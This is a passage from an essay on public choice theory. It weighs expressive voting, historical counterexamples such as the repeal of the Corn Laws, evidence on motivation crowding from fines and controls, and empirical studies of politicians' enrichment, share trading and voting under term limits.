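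Adding D to the formula allows it to predict that people will vote, but if the theorist sets D at whatever amount is needed, the formula doesn't explain why they vote. D has to imply something else as well. It might imply, for example, that people who tell a pollster in March that voting is a duty will turn out more often in November, even in elections that nobody expects to be close.

Higher turnout in close races is harder for the theory to explain than it seems. The formula does predict it, but if a close race makes a voter's chance of deciding the result ten times higher, her vote is still worth only 60 cents, less than the $5 cost of the trip. In 1989, Munger and Gary Cox had published evidence that party elites put more resources into close races, which raises turnout. Self-interest can explain the campaign managers' effort, because a manager who can bring out 10,000 voters, unlike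 a single voter, has a real chance of changing a close result. Green and Shapiro cited this finding against rational choice theory, and Munger replied that if he and Cox weren't rational choice theorists, nobody was.

Other defenders thought the theory could explain why voters act on principle. Lee (1988), in *Politics, Ideology, and the Power of Public Choice*, regarded the private-interest assumption as the school's major strength. *Public Choice: The Rest of the Story* (1988), a reply to Machan, argued that the model needs no change to allow for ideology, because people give up little when they express ideology through political choices. In Cafe Hayek's *Public Choice and Ideas* (2014), Boudreaux compares a racist restaurant owner, who loses the profit from every customer he turns away, with a racist voter, who loses almost nothing by voting for a racist candidate.

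According to the theory of expressive voting, people may vote for a policy because supporting it gives them satisfaction, even if they would not choose to pay for it themselves. Suppose a proposed tax to fund homeless shelters would cost a voter $500, and supporting the shelters gives her satisfaction worth $1. She would not donate $500 to get that satisfaction, but if her vote has a 1-in-17,000 chance of deciding the matter, voting for the tax costs her an expected three cents, so she votes for it. If most people reason as she does, the tax passes and everybody pays $500 that few of them would have donated.

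Tullock had made a related argument in 1984. As Munger summarises it, people are charitable to a limited extent, rarely giving away more than 5 per cent of their income, but a vote for public goods or aid to the poor costs them so little that even limited charity can decide how they vote. Scholars still disagree about how many voters put the public first. ProSocial World's *We Like to Think People Vote Against Their Self Interest* quotes a 2008 book that reported a scholarly consensus that self-interest is not a major influence on how people vote, then sharply disagrees and explains why.

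Expressive voting lets the theory explain how voters behave, but it helps much less with officials. The director of works decides the contract alone, so if she refuses the retirement job, she loses all of its value and not a tiny fraction of it. She can't be refusing because she has little to lose. A member of a large assembly is somewhere between her and a voter. Hume thought that people behave worse in such bodies because they share the blame for doing wrong, but each member also gives up less by doing right.

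### What defenders claim for the theory

Munger was responding to Leif Lewin, a Swedish political scientist whose 1991 book collected evidence that voters, politicians and civil servants often act for the public. Munger accepted the evidence about voters and politicians. He called *Homo economicus* "a sociopath" and said that no society could survive if people constantly looked for chances to cheat. But he defended the assumption of self-interest as a way of asking what institutions would look like if people were selfish.

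In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), David Mayhew imagined members of Congress who cared only about re-election, worked out how they would organise the institution, and found that the real Congress was organised very much that way. The match is impressive, but a public-spirited member might want some of the same arrangements. A seat on the agriculture committee helps a member from a farming district win votes, and it also helps her look after farmers. The match would be stronger evidence of self-interest if Mayhew had also worked out how dutiful members would organise Congress and found a worse fit.

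Munger replies that nobody has produced a rival model to compare. Kenneth Shepsle, another political scientist, invoked the first rule of wing-walking, which is not to let go of one thing until you have hold of something else. Green and Shapiro answered that they would first like some confidence that the aircraft was airborne. Both sides have a point. Predicting the effect of a new rule requires a model, even a poor one, but people can recognize that a claim is false without having a replacement for it.

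Munger also argues that motives matter less than information. A public-spirited voter has as little reason to study the budget as a selfish one, and is just as easy for politicians to mislead. This seems largely right about voters, but officials often have the information. In Niskanen's model, the public loses because the head of the bureau hides the true cost from the legislature. A head who sincerely believes in more refuse collection might hide it too, but an honest one would disclose it, and the loss would disappear.

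The most useful reply is that the theory predicts how behaviour changes when incentives change, and was never meant to explain the whole of behaviour. Suppose that 20 of 100 directors of works choose the more expensive firm, and that only 5 do so after the city imposes a waiting period on jobs with contractors. The other 80 directors were never tempted, so it would be false to say that directors mainly pursue money. The prediction that a waiting period would save money was correct all the same. It needed only Buchanan's weaker version of the claim, in which economic self-interest is one motive among several. (Critics add that a rule may also offend some of the 80, in which case the prediction could be wrong even about the direction of the change.)

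Ferejohn and Satz, replying to Green and Shapiro, conceded that a single account of how people choose may hold only in certain domains. If so, researchers should be able to say in advance where self-interest will predict behavior well. It plausibly would where officials have a lot at stake personally and face little scrutiny.

The assumption of self-interest might also predict officials' decisions well because honest people fool themselves. Zamir and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2018), in *Explaining Self-Interested Behavior of Public-Spirited Policy Makers*, found it puzzling that public choice predicts government decisions quite successfully even though behavioural research shows that officials do not necessarily maximise their own utility. To explain this, they drew on research into how well-intentioned people come to act in their own interest. A director who would never take a bribe may still think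 the more expensive firm's drawings look more professional after a pleasant lunch with its owner. Her preference would be sincere, but the residents would still pay the extra $2 million.

### The Corn Laws and the slave trade

Some historical events seem to contradict public choice theory. Steve Davies, of the Institute of Economic Affairs in London, argues in a recent essay that this is why historians are more sceptical of the theory than economists are. His main example is the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, which kept foreign grain out unless the domestic price was very high. In the 1820s Parliament replaced the ban with duties that rose as the price fell, which had much the same effect.

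By Davies's account, the Corn Laws made bread more expensive for the poorer half of the population, hurt the next 40 per cent by holding back the economy, and greatly benefited the top 10 per cent, above all the landowners. Landowners filled the House of Lords and controlled many seats in the Commons, so they closely fit Olson's description of a small group with a large stake. Yet a Manchester association whose first meeting drew eight people grew into the Anti-Corn Law League, founded in 1839, which came to have 800 employees. In 1846 the Conservative prime minister, Robert Peel, split his party to get repeal through Parliament, and the laws were gone three years later.

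Davies stresses that the League did almost everything a student of public choice would have advised against. It addressed the general public instead of a few powerful people. It relied more on moral arguments about class and the purpose of government than on economic ones. It refused compromises such as a gentler scale of duties, and insisted on immediate and total repeal.

A defender can answer that supporters of repeal had a concentrated interest too. Manchester was the centre of the cotton trade, and the League's leaders, Richard Cobden and John Bright, were both in the business. Foreigners who sold grain to Britain could afford to buy more British cloth, and cheaper bread would ease the pressure for higher wages. *Critical Juncture Theory and the Repeal of the British Corn Laws* summarises the work of Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey, who thinks that industrialists' growing interest in repeal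 and landowners' declining interest in protection encouraged politicians to support repeal. She also gives weight to ideas and institutions.

Schonhardt-Bailey also studied the votes of members of Parliament, who seemed to be acting against their own economic and political interests. According to *One case to rule them all* (2009), a review of her book, she showed that they voted as delegates of their constituents while claiming to follow their own judgement of what was right. That behaviour is not much of a problem for public choice, but Peel's is harder for it to explain, because he lost office within days of winning the vote.

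These answers weaken Davies's example but don't refute it. After a campaign has won, one can nearly always find somebody on the winning side who stood to make money, and if the theory's users identify the concentrated interest only afterwards, they are open to Green and Shapiro's complaint. On the other hand, Davies chose his cases because they are famous victories. To know whether the theory's pessimism is justified, one would have to count the campaigns against privilege that failed, most of which nobody remembers. A few exceptions are compatible with the claim that small groups usually win, but not with the claim, which Davies thinks many of the theory's users make, that trying to abolish a privilege outright is a waste of effort.

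Davies mentions the campaigns against the slave trade and colonial slavery only briefly, but he considers them even stronger evidence. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 against the wishes of merchants and planters who had a great deal to lose, and the people who petitioned for the ban had little or nothing to gain. Expressive politics explains part of this, because signing a petition takes little effort, but it does not explain why the organisers gave years to the cause. A defender of public choice can point out that when Parliament abolished slavery in most of the colonies in 1833, it voted £20 million in compensation to the slave owners and nothing to the enslaved. Self-interest accounts well for who received the money, but not for why Parliament was willing to spend so much on abolition.

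### *Democracy in Chains*

Nancy MacLean, a historian at Duke University, attacked the school's purposes in *Democracy in Chains* (2017). She argued that public choice served a political programme to protect property owners from majorities. In her account, the programme began in Virginia while the state was resisting school desegregation, and later drew on money from rich donors such as Charles Koch. Part of her evidence is that Buchanan and a colleague argued for school vouchers in 1959, when segregationists also wanted them. The two men used race-neutral economic language, which MacLean presented as a cover for the segregationist cause.

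Her critics, including historians of economics, replied that she quotes nothing to show that Buchanan wanted vouchers in order to keep schools segregated. They also complained that she had seen only some of his papers, which she herself said were too disordered to review systematically. Some cited a 1988 article in which Brennan and Buchanan worried that public choice might erode confidence in government. In a passage that Cafe Hayek reprints, the two wrote that their "cynical" model could be defended on moral grounds if its purpose was to improve the rules of politics. Someone who only wanted to discredit government would hardly write this, although an article from 1988 is weak evidence of Buchanan's aims in 1959. Whatever he intended, vouchers could also have helped white families in Virginia avoid integrated schools, so his judgement would still be open to criticism even if he had no segregationist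 motive.

Even if MacLean's charge were entirely true, it would have no bearing on how selfish officials are. People with a political purpose can say true things, and finding out whether directors of works favour future employers requires looking at the contracts. Her charge does give readers a reason to ask which questions the school neglected, for instance whether its economists studied their donors' privileges as closely as those of civil servants. It also resembles public choice reasoning, since it explains what economists wrote by the interests of the people who paid for it. Readers who find that explanation plausible for professors can hardly rule out a similar one for heads of bureaus.

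## Whether rules built on distrust weaken public spirit

If officials have mixed motives, a rule written for the selfish ones also applies to everyone else, who may resent it. Brennan and Buchanan assumed that people keep the same motives under different rules. The Swiss economist Bruno Frey thought that rules could change people's motives. In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997), he argued that laws which express distrust risk destroying the goodwill of citizens and politicians towards the state. He wanted rules that expressed less distrust, but he still wanted a constitution strict enough to deter people from exploiting it.

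### How a rule can weaken a motive

Suppose the city starts requiring a second signature on every contract that its director of works awards. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001), in *Trusting Constitutions*, described two ways such a control might make an honest director less careful, both forms of crowding out. She may feel that the decision is no longer hers and leave the second official to check whether the price is fair. Or she may conclude that the city has never noticed her honesty and see less point in being honest.

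A penalty can also make a duty seem like something officials can pay to avoid. If the city charges directors $500 for filing their accounts late, one who used to file on time out of duty may decide that paying entitles her to file late. Strict rules may also drive away people who took the job to use their judgement on the public's behalf.

Frey and colleagues expected the opposite effect, crowding in, when people feel that a rule supports them. They thought this more likely if people had helped make the rule. They expected crowding out to be worst when the person imposing a control deals closely with the person under it.

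Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, pointed out that a penalty still deters shirking, which improves performance, but may also reduce the satisfaction of doing a job well, which worsens it. The net result depends on which effect is larger, and that can differ between officials.

Suppose a city's selfish food inspectors each skip 20 visits a year and its public-spirited ones each skip 2. The city then introduces a fine for each missed visit. The selfish inspectors now skip 8, because skipping costs them money. The public-spirited ones now skip 6, because they feel that paying the fine settles the matter.

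| Selfish inspectors out of 100 | Missed visits without the fine | Missed visits with the fine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 380 | 620 |
| 25 | 650 | 650 |
| 50 | 1,100 | 700 |

The fine gains 12 visits from each selfish inspector and loses 4 from each public-spirited one, so it helps only if more than a quarter of the inspectors are selfish. If it also makes a public-spirited inspector resign and a selfish one replaces her, only two more visits are lost, because both kinds of inspector behave almost alike under the fine. The bigger loss would be in work the fine doesn't cover, such as how carefully inspectors check the kitchen.

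### Late parents

The best-known evidence comes from private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded late pick-ups at ten of them for 20 weeks in 1998. From the fifth week through the sixteenth, six randomly chosen centres charged parents 10 shekels (a little under $3) per child for being ten or more minutes late.

Before the fine, those six centres averaged 8 late pick-ups a week each. The average was about 16 while the fine was in force and about 19 in the four weeks after it ended. At the four centres without a fine, the average gradually fell from 10 to about 8.

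The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and that the fine let them pay for her time instead. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that, because the contract did not say what would happen to parents who came late, some may have feared that the centre would eventually expel their child. They then learned from the fine that they faced nothing worse than a small charge. The weekly figures fit this explanation quite well. Late pick-ups fell to 6.5 per centre in the first week of the fine, then rose to about 17 over the next three weeks, as though parents were testing how the centres would react. But the figures could also reflect a gradual change in what parents thought acceptable. If fear had been keeping parents punctual, the study offers little evidence about virtue.

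A French town got the opposite result. In January 2013 Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, began to penalise late pick-ups at its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents beforehand and had stressed the nuisance to staff, not the cost. Penalties were higher for longer delays and for richer parents, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Any of these might explain the difference from Haifa. There was no comparison group, because every centre adopted the penalty at once. Lateness was also much rarer to begin with, at about one pick-up in 160, against about one in 20 in Haifa.

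*Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, asked people in an online survey to imagine the Haifa situation. Fines reduced how often respondents expected to be late and did not change their moral judgment of lateness. These were early results about hypothetical pick-ups, and people may not know how they would behave after a month of small fines.

### Students and taxpayers

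Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested the effect of distrust more directly. In their experiment, an agent received 120 points and decided how many to pass to a principal, who got two points for each one the agent gave up. Before the agent decided, the principal could insist on a minimum. When the minimum was 10 points, agents gave about 23 on average if the principal left them free, and between 17 and 18 if the principal insisted on the minimum. Most agents gave less when controlled, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw the control as a sign of distrust.

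Other experimenters repeated the study three times with 364 students and mostly found that control had only small negative effects. Yet in a questionnaire about imaginary jobs, their students answered much as the original students had. People may therefore be more likely to say that control would demotivate them than to act that way, which is a reason for caution about survey evidence on either side.

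Much of the older evidence concerns payment. Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste store nearby. According to *Why Motives Matter* (2014), a note in the *Yale Law Journal*, half said yes when offered no money, but only a quarter did when offered between $2,175 and $6,525. Only 6 per cent said they saw the money as a sign of danger, which might otherwise have explained the drop.

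Psychologists have run many laboratory experiments on rewards, but they disagree about how to count them. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined the existing studies and concluded that it was largely a myth that rewards weaken interest in a task. Edward Deci and two colleagues replied in 1999 with an analysis of 68 experiments, which found that rewards reliably weakened people's interest in tasks they had enjoyed. Frey and Jegen sided with Deci, partly because Cameron and Pierce had included dull tasks, where there was no interest to lose. Constança Esteves-Sorenson and Robert Broce (2022) tested the claim about enjoyable tasks in the field, and their results went against the earlier evidence. Their study bears more on enjoyment than on duty, and enjoyment is probably not why a director refuses a retirement job.

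Frey's evidence on constitutions comes from Swiss taxpayers. He and his colleagues compared the cantons in 1965, 1970 and 1978, allowing for differences in income, tax rates, audits and fines. In the third of cantons with the most direct democracy, the share of income that taxpayers concealed was 7.7 percentage points below the average across cantons, or about 1,600 francs less per taxpayer. In the purely representative cantons, it was 4 points above the average. Neither audits nor the size of fines had a clear effect.

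Later Swiss work supports this view. *Tax Morale and Institutions* (2003) used individual survey responses and found that direct democratic rights and trust in government were both associated with a greater willingness to pay tax. In *Trust Breeds Trust*, Feld and Frey (2000) surveyed the tax authorities of all 26 cantons and linked how the authorities treated taxpayers to citizens' political rights. But the causation may run the other way, with honest communities being more likely to choose referendums and polite tax inspectors.

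Frey and colleagues also compared tax systems they classed as trusting, in Switzerland and the United States, with ones they classed as distrusting, in Germany, France and Italy, where evasion was higher. They counted deducting tax from income before people receive it as a sign of distrust, but American employers have deducted tax from wages since the 1940s, which makes the United States a questionable example of trust. Governments may also become distrustful because their citizens evade tax.

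The Swiss findings are a weaker objection to Brennan and Buchanan than they first seem. A referendum shows trust in citizens, but it also controls officials by letting citizens overrule their representatives. Someone who thinks politicians are knaves could therefore welcome all of these results.

### From parents to officials

None of these people were officials, and the differences could make the effect on officials weaker or stronger. A Haifa parent faced a $3 fine, while an official who breaks a serious rule may lose her career. Gneezy and Rustichini doubted that anyone would be late if the fine were very large. In Kosfeld and Falk's experiment, a particular person chose to control a particular agent and could have left that agent alone, whereas a waiting period that has applied to every director for thirty years doesn't single anyone out for distrust. Frey's view that crowding out is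 worst in close personal relationships suggests that constitutional rules should do less damage than a suspicious supervisor.

On the other hand, officials may have more to lose. A parent's punctuality is easy to check, but much of an official's work isn't, and the public depends on her doing it well when nobody is looking. If a rule makes her stop caring, no fine can replace what she used to do unasked. (Field studies of pay and recruitment in government are better evidence on this than anything involving parents.)

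Defenders can also argue that such rules may support public spirit. Holding office tempts people whatever the constitution says, and firm limits may help them resist. In the example of the padded budgets, a rule against padding lets honest department heads trust one another. An official who sees cheats caught under a rule may feel protected by it, especially if she has been losing promotions to them.

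### Designing incentives when motives respond

*Social preferences and public economics* (Bowles and Hwang, 2008) showed that even when penalties and rewards crowd out public spirit, it isn't always right for a government to use them less.

In Bowles and Hwang's model, people contribute to a public project partly for money and partly because they value contributing. The number λ (lambda) measures how much each dollar of incentive changes the moral value of contributing. If λ is zero, the two motives add up, as Hume and most later economists assumed. If λ is −0.5, each dollar destroys 50 cents' worth of moral motivation, so it has half its expected effect. If λ is below −1, each dollar destroys more motivation than it adds, and people contribute less than they would with no incentive. Bowles and Hwang call this strong crowding out and give the Haifa fine as an example.

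Suppose a city wants a certain number of residents to train in first aid, and the last one it needs would have to gain $30 more from training to take part. The incentive it must offer is

incentive = 30 / (1 + λ)

With λ at zero, $30 is enough. At −0.5 the city must offer $60, and at −0.9 it must offer $300. At −1 or below no amount will work, and the city should drop the incentive. So when crowding out is partial, a planner who has to reach a target must offer a larger incentive than a planner unaware of crowding out would.

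If the planner has no fixed target and wants people to be as well off as possible, whether crowding out calls for a smaller or larger incentive depends on the project. It calls for a smaller one when each extra contribution is worth about the same however many there are, but can call for a larger one when contributions are worth much more if they are scarce. In one of Bowles and Hwang's simulations, with 10,000 people, strengthening crowding out by moving λ from zero to −0.9 raised the best subsidy by about 15 per cent, from 0.671 to 0.769, while the average contribution fell to about a ninth of its earlier level, from 0.215 to 0.024.

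In the model, a penalty can work and still reduce goodwill, so evidence that it works doesn't rule out a negative λ. If a waiting period reduces the number of directors who choose the more expensive firm, the rule might still have worked better had it offended nobody.

Bowles and Hwang drew on the economist Albert Hirschman, who thought that a ban could work better than a charge of the same cost because a ban marks the conduct as wrong. In rules for officials, a waiting period or a law against bribery sets a standard that honest directors already accept, while a schedule of small fines encourages them to calculate whether breaking the rule is worthwhile. Bowles and Hwang concluded that good constitutions should harness selfish motives and also cultivate public-spirited ones. That is sensible, but their formula needs a value for λ, and nobody has a reliable one for directors of works.

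### Whether the theory itself makes people selfish

A related charge is that teaching people to expect selfishness makes them selfish. In 1993 Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan published an experiment in which American students played a game. As with the padded budgets, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Economics students betrayed their partners about 60 per cent of the time and other students about 39 per cent. The researchers also asked students, at the start and end of a term, whether they would return a lost envelope of money or report a billing error in their favour. Students in a microeconomics class taught by a game theorist became more cynical over the term than astronomy students did.

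The difference in the game might only show that selfish people choose economics. Frey might have been expected to believe that studying economics makes people less generous, but he and Stephan Meier examined what Zurich students gave to two university funds for other students and concluded that any lack of generosity came from who had enrolled, not from studying economics. The before-and-after questions are better at separating the effect of teaching from the choice of subject, but they only record what students say they would do. When Anthony Yezer and two colleagues left envelopes containing $10 in American classrooms, economics students returned 56 per cent of them and other students 31 per cent. Economics students may therefore simply have learned to answer questionnaires more frankly.

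These studies concern economics in general, but Brennan and Buchanan addressed the charge against public choice itself in "Is Public Choice Immoral?", a 1988 response to writers such as Kelman that some of MacLean's critics cited. They thought that describing politicians as self-interested might weaken the expectation that politicians should serve the public, and that some politicians would then behave worse. Their defence was that the model was meant to improve the rules. This justifies their own use of it, but they couldn't control how others used it. A newspaper reader who learns that "they're all in it for themselves" gets the cynicism without any constitutional reform. It is unknown whether this has changed how officials behave, and most of them have never taken a course in public choice.

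### When the objection succeeds

The earlier comparison of a rule's drawbacks and benefits can also include crowding out. If the waiting period hardly affected honest directors, it was worth having once about one director in a hundred was corrupt. If it instead offends one honest director in a hundred so much that she starts to behave like a corrupt one, it is worth having only if about two directors in a hundred were corrupt to begin with. If it turns one honest director in ten, that threshold rises to ten in a hundred.

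The objection therefore holds against a particular rule when most officials were already behaving well and the rule worsens the conduct of enough of them to outweigh the misconduct it prevents among the rest. This is most likely where the work is hard to observe, so the rule cannot enforce what officials used to do out of goodwill, and where officials take the rule as a personal accusation or treat its penalties as fees for breaking it. It is much less likely when the rule is a general ban on conduct that honest officials already think is wrong. Even where the objection holds, a designer should first ask whether the same rule would offend less if officials helped write it, as parents did in Asnières.

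The objection would defeat the worst-case assumption as a whole only if it applied to most of the rules that the assumption recommends, and the evidence is far from showing that. The evidence does refute the belief that rules designed for knaves do honest people no harm. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed starting with mild checks and adding sanctions only when those fail. His approach suits missed inspections, where the city can risk some abuse to find out who can't be trusted. It doesn't suit the command of an army, where a single abuse may leave nobody able to correct the next.

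*Why Motives Matter* raises the different objection that losing a good motive is regrettable even if conduct improves. A city might reasonably prefer inspectors who care about food poisoning to inspectors who fear a fine, even if the caring ones miss a few more visits. Restaurant customers may disagree, since the missed visits could put them at risk.

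## Evidence on elected politicians

No study can measure directly how selfish a politician is. But researchers can answer several narrower questions with the help of wills, audits and voting records:

1. Do politicians get richer because they hold office?
2. Do they behave differently when the rewards for good behaviour change?
3. How do they vote when their own money is hardly at stake?
4. Are the people who enter politics abler or more honest than everyone else?

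A politician who responds to incentives isn't necessarily selfish. Suppose a governor wants to raise taxes to pay for better schools, but most voters oppose the increase. She keeps taxes low while she can run again, because losing office would end her hopes for the schools, and raises taxes in her last term. A governor who wanted the money for his friends' companies would do the same. According to *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, which combines a model of politicians with evidence from elections for governor, those who cannot run again may choose policies closer to their own preferences. Those preferences could be generous or greedy, and finding out which requires looking at what politicians do once they no longer face reelection.

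### Getting rich in office

Many politicians were wealthy before they entered politics, so comparing their wealth with that of ordinary citizens shows little about whether they profited from office. Economists prefer to compare candidates who narrowly won with candidates who narrowly lost. If luck decided the result, the two groups should be alike except that the winners took office.

Indian law requires candidates to disclose their assets. Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2014), in *The Private Returns to Public Office*, used these disclosures to follow candidates for state office, and found that winners' assets grew 3 to 5 per cent a year faster than those of runners-up, even in close elections. Over a five-year term, this gap would leave a winner roughly 16 to 28 per cent richer than an otherwise similar loser. The gap was wider in more corrupt states and for ministers, which is hard to explain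 if winners were simply saving their salaries.

The disclosures are the study's main weakness. Politicians fill them in themselves and can leave out hidden assets, which would make the true gap larger than the one measured. But measuring growth takes two disclosures, so the study covers only people who stood for election again. If the losers who did best in business gave up politics, the study would overstate the gap.

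Lehne et al. (2017) point out that earlier studies show politicians getting richer, which doesn't always mean the public gets poorer. They looked instead at who won contracts to build rural roads in India. After a close election, the share of contractors with the same surname as the winning politician rose from about 4 per cent to about 7 per cent, though a shared surname is only a rough sign of a connection. The roads also cost more, and some that officials had recorded as finished did not exist, which was a clear loss to the villages.

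British politicians could legally profit by joining company boards while serving in Parliament. Nigel Lawson resigned as Chancellor of the Exchequer in late 1989, and four months later, while still an MP, he joined the board of Barclays Bank for £100,000 a year, about four times his MP's pay. The bank's market value rose by nearly £90 million on the afternoon of the announcement. Eggers and Hainmueller (2009) describe this case in *MPs for Sale?* and then ask whether it was typical. To find out, they looked up the estates of 427 Conservative and Labour candidates who had stood for Parliament between 1950 and 1970 and had since died.

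Conservatives who barely won election left estates of about £546,000 in 2007 prices, compared with about £298,000 for those who barely lost. Winning also more than tripled a Conservative's chance of later becoming a director of a publicly traded company, and directors' fees could account for a sizable part of the difference in wealth. Labour winners left about 18 per cent less than Labour losers, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

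The estimates are imprecise because few candidates in the sample had close races. The Conservative gain of 83 per cent could plausibly be as small as 8 per cent or as large as 212. Estates also leave out anything the politicians spent. But Eggers and Hainmueller found no comparable jump in wealth at the other points they tested, such as between candidates who won by slightly less and slightly more than ten percentage points.

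They argue that the few trade unions that paid for the Labour Party had enough control over its MPs to stop them from selling their services to anyone else, while none of the Conservatives' many donors had that kind of control. They do not credit Labour MPs with better characters. The data on estates can't rule out that Labour and Conservative politicians also wanted different things from a seat in Parliament. The data also don't show what the firms were buying. A company may hire an MP because he knows how Whitehall works, which need not harm the public.

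### Share trading in Congress

Members of the US Congress hear about regulations and contracts before investors do, so they could make money by trading shares. In 2004 Alan Ziobrowski and colleagues reported that the shares senators bought between 1993 and 1998 later beat the market by about ten percentage points a year. However, most senators bought no individual shares in a given year, so a few large traders could have strongly affected the result.

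In *Capitol losses*, Eggers and Hainmueller reexamined stock trades by members of Congress from 1985 to 2001, added those from 2004 to 2008, and found no sign of inside information in either period. They also reconstructed the members' actual portfolios, which generally did worse than the market. Earlier studies had tested hypothetical portfolios made up only of recent trades, which can do well even when a member's actual holdings do badly.

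In 2012 Congress passed the STOCK Act, which prohibits members and their staff from trading on non-public information. Belmont, Sacerdote and Van Hoek (2020) concluded in *Relief Rally* that senators were no better than the rest of us at picking stocks. Chen and Sacerdote (2026) studied all members and their immediate families from 2012 to 2023 in *Capital in the Capitol*, and found that on average their portfolios at best matched the market. Members tended to hold what financial professionals recommended, and to trade when small investors on social media were inclined to trade.

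Wei and Zhou (2025), in *"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill*, got a very different result by looking only at the stock trades of leaders, such as Speakers and party whips. They matched each leader with an ordinary member of similar age, tenure, party, chamber and gender. Before promotion, the future leaders did no better than their matches, and both groups generally trailed simple benchmarks. After promotion, the leaders' returns were 47 percentage points a year higher than those of their matches.

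Only 20 leaders traded both before and after promotion between the mid-1990s and 2021, so a few very profitable purchases might account for much of that figure. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size. The details of the trades are more persuasive. In their summary of the research, Wei and Zhou report that leaders' trades anticipated news that company executives would have known in advance, such as dividend increases, but not outside shocks such as lawsuits. Leaders also tended to sell before a firm ran into investigations or hearings. Firms whose shares they bought went on to receive more federal contracts, including a higher share awarded without competition. The trades alone can't show whether leaders misused information by trading on contracts they merely knew about or misused their office by helping to arrange them.

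The findings conflict less than they seem to. If 20 of the 535 members of Congress each earned an extra 47 points, and every member counted equally, the average would rise by less than two points. The 20 were not all leaders at the same time, so the real effect would be even smaller. Members can therefore trade like other amateurs on average even if a handful do much better. *Electoral Pressure and Strategic Disclosure of Congressional Trades*, a 2026 conference paper, supports this view. It uses members' disclosure habits to identify a suspicious minority who consistently trade more profitably than their peers. A member who fails to report a trade faces what the American Council on Science and Health's *The Congressional Stock Portfolio* calls a modest fine of $200, which someone with a large portfolio may well regard as the price of not reporting.

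### When politicians cannot run again

Many American states limit how many terms a governor may serve. In *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?*, Besley and Case (1995) compared governors from 1950 to 1986 who were in their last permitted term with those who could run again. Taxes and spending differed between the two groups when the governor was a Democrat, and state income was lower when the governor could not run again.

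Besley and Case built their model around opportunism, the idea that the hope of re-election keeps governors honest or hard-working. But laziness and greed aren't confined to one party, so opportunism alone does not explain why the effect depended on the governor being a Democrat. It would make sense quite well if Democratic governors believed in public services and had been holding back for fear of the voters. Besley and Case also found effects on minimum wages and on the insurance that employers must provide for injured workers, neither of which makes a governor any money.

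Another problem with the comparison is that governors in their last term have often won more elections than the others. In *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose dealt with this by using the fact that some states allowed only one term and others two.

| | Cannot run again | Can run again |
|---|---|---|
| **First term** | Governor in a one-term state | Governor in a two-term state |
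| **Second term** | Governor in a two-term state | Governor in a state with no limit |

Two first-term governors have equal experience, so if only one can run again, any difference between them should come from the prospect of another election. If neither can run again but one is in her second term, any difference should come from competence, because the second-term governor has more practice and voters have already re-elected her. Economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, under both first-term governors who could run again and second-term governors than under first-term governors who could not run again. The prospect of another election and greater competence had effects of about the same size.

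The gap that Besley and Case found between governors who could run again and those who could not faded as states replaced one-term limits with two-term limits. This change meant that voters had already re-elected more of the governors who could not run again. These governors had less reason to please voters but were better at the job, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. States did not choose their limits at random, though, so some of the differences may come from the states rather than the governors.

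Audits of Brazilian mayors provide clearer evidence of dishonesty. Mayors there may serve only two terms in a row. From 2003 the federal government chose towns by public lottery and sent auditors to check how they had used federal money. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used the auditors' reports to compare mayors in their first and second terms. First-term mayors, who could run again, misappropriated 27 per cent less. The difference was larger where residents had less access to information and where courts were less likely to punish corruption.

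Second-term mayors may steal more because they have learned how, so Ferraz and Finan also compared them with first-term mayors who later won re-election and with first-term mayors who had previous political experience. Second-term mayors still misappropriated more. This conduct is also hard to explain as sincere conviction about policy. Bastos, who studies whether Brazilian mayors profit from office, describes one who put up a public building on land that he owned and was leasing to the town. Still, the hope of re-election reduced misappropriation by only about a quarter, and many of the audited mayors had apparently stolen nothing even when they had no election to face.

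The desire for re-election can also tempt politicians to misbehave, for example by spending heavily just before a vote. Adi Brender and Allan Drazen (2005) studied 68 democracies between 1960 and 2001 and found that deficits rose in election years only in countries holding their first few elections since becoming democracies. In a 2008 study of 74 countries, they found no evidence that deficits helped leaders win, and voters in richer countries were less likely to re-elect leaders who ran them.

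Politicians in old and new democracies presumably want re-election about equally, so the difference probably lies in what voters know and will reward. Even in an old democracy, though, a government can move money from water pipes to parks without changing total spending, and a study of deficits won't detect it. Old democracies don't always prevent extra borrowing either. In the Italian towns described earlier, looser deficit limits led to more borrowing where the mayor could run again.

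### Voting by conviction

If politicians care only about winning, they should vote as their constituents wish. Steven Levitt (1996), in *How Do Senators Vote?*, estimated how much weight US senators put on different influences. Voters' wishes received only about a quarter of the weight. The party line received some, but the senator's own ideology received the most.

Levitt could not observe senators' ideology, so he inferred it from how each senator's votes differed, year after year, from what voters' preferences and party would predict. Loyalty to a group of donors, or anything else that stays constant throughout a career, could produce the same pattern. His result is strong evidence against the idea that senators follow the median voter, but weaker evidence that they follow their consciences.

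David Lee, Enrico Moretti and Matthew Butler asked in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (2004) whether elections change politicians' positions or merely decide which politician gets to vote. They used close elections to the House of Representatives and a score from 0 to 100 for how liberal each member's votes were. Democrats who barely won scored about 48 points higher than Republicans who barely won, although both represented evenly divided districts. These members did not converge, unlike the parties in the tax example, which competition drove to the middle voter's 20 per cent.

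A narrow win also gives a party an advantage next time. It raised the chance that a Democrat would hold the seat after the following election by 48 percentage points. Suppose members simply vote as they like. The seat's score after that next election should then be higher by

0.48 × 48 ≈ 23 points

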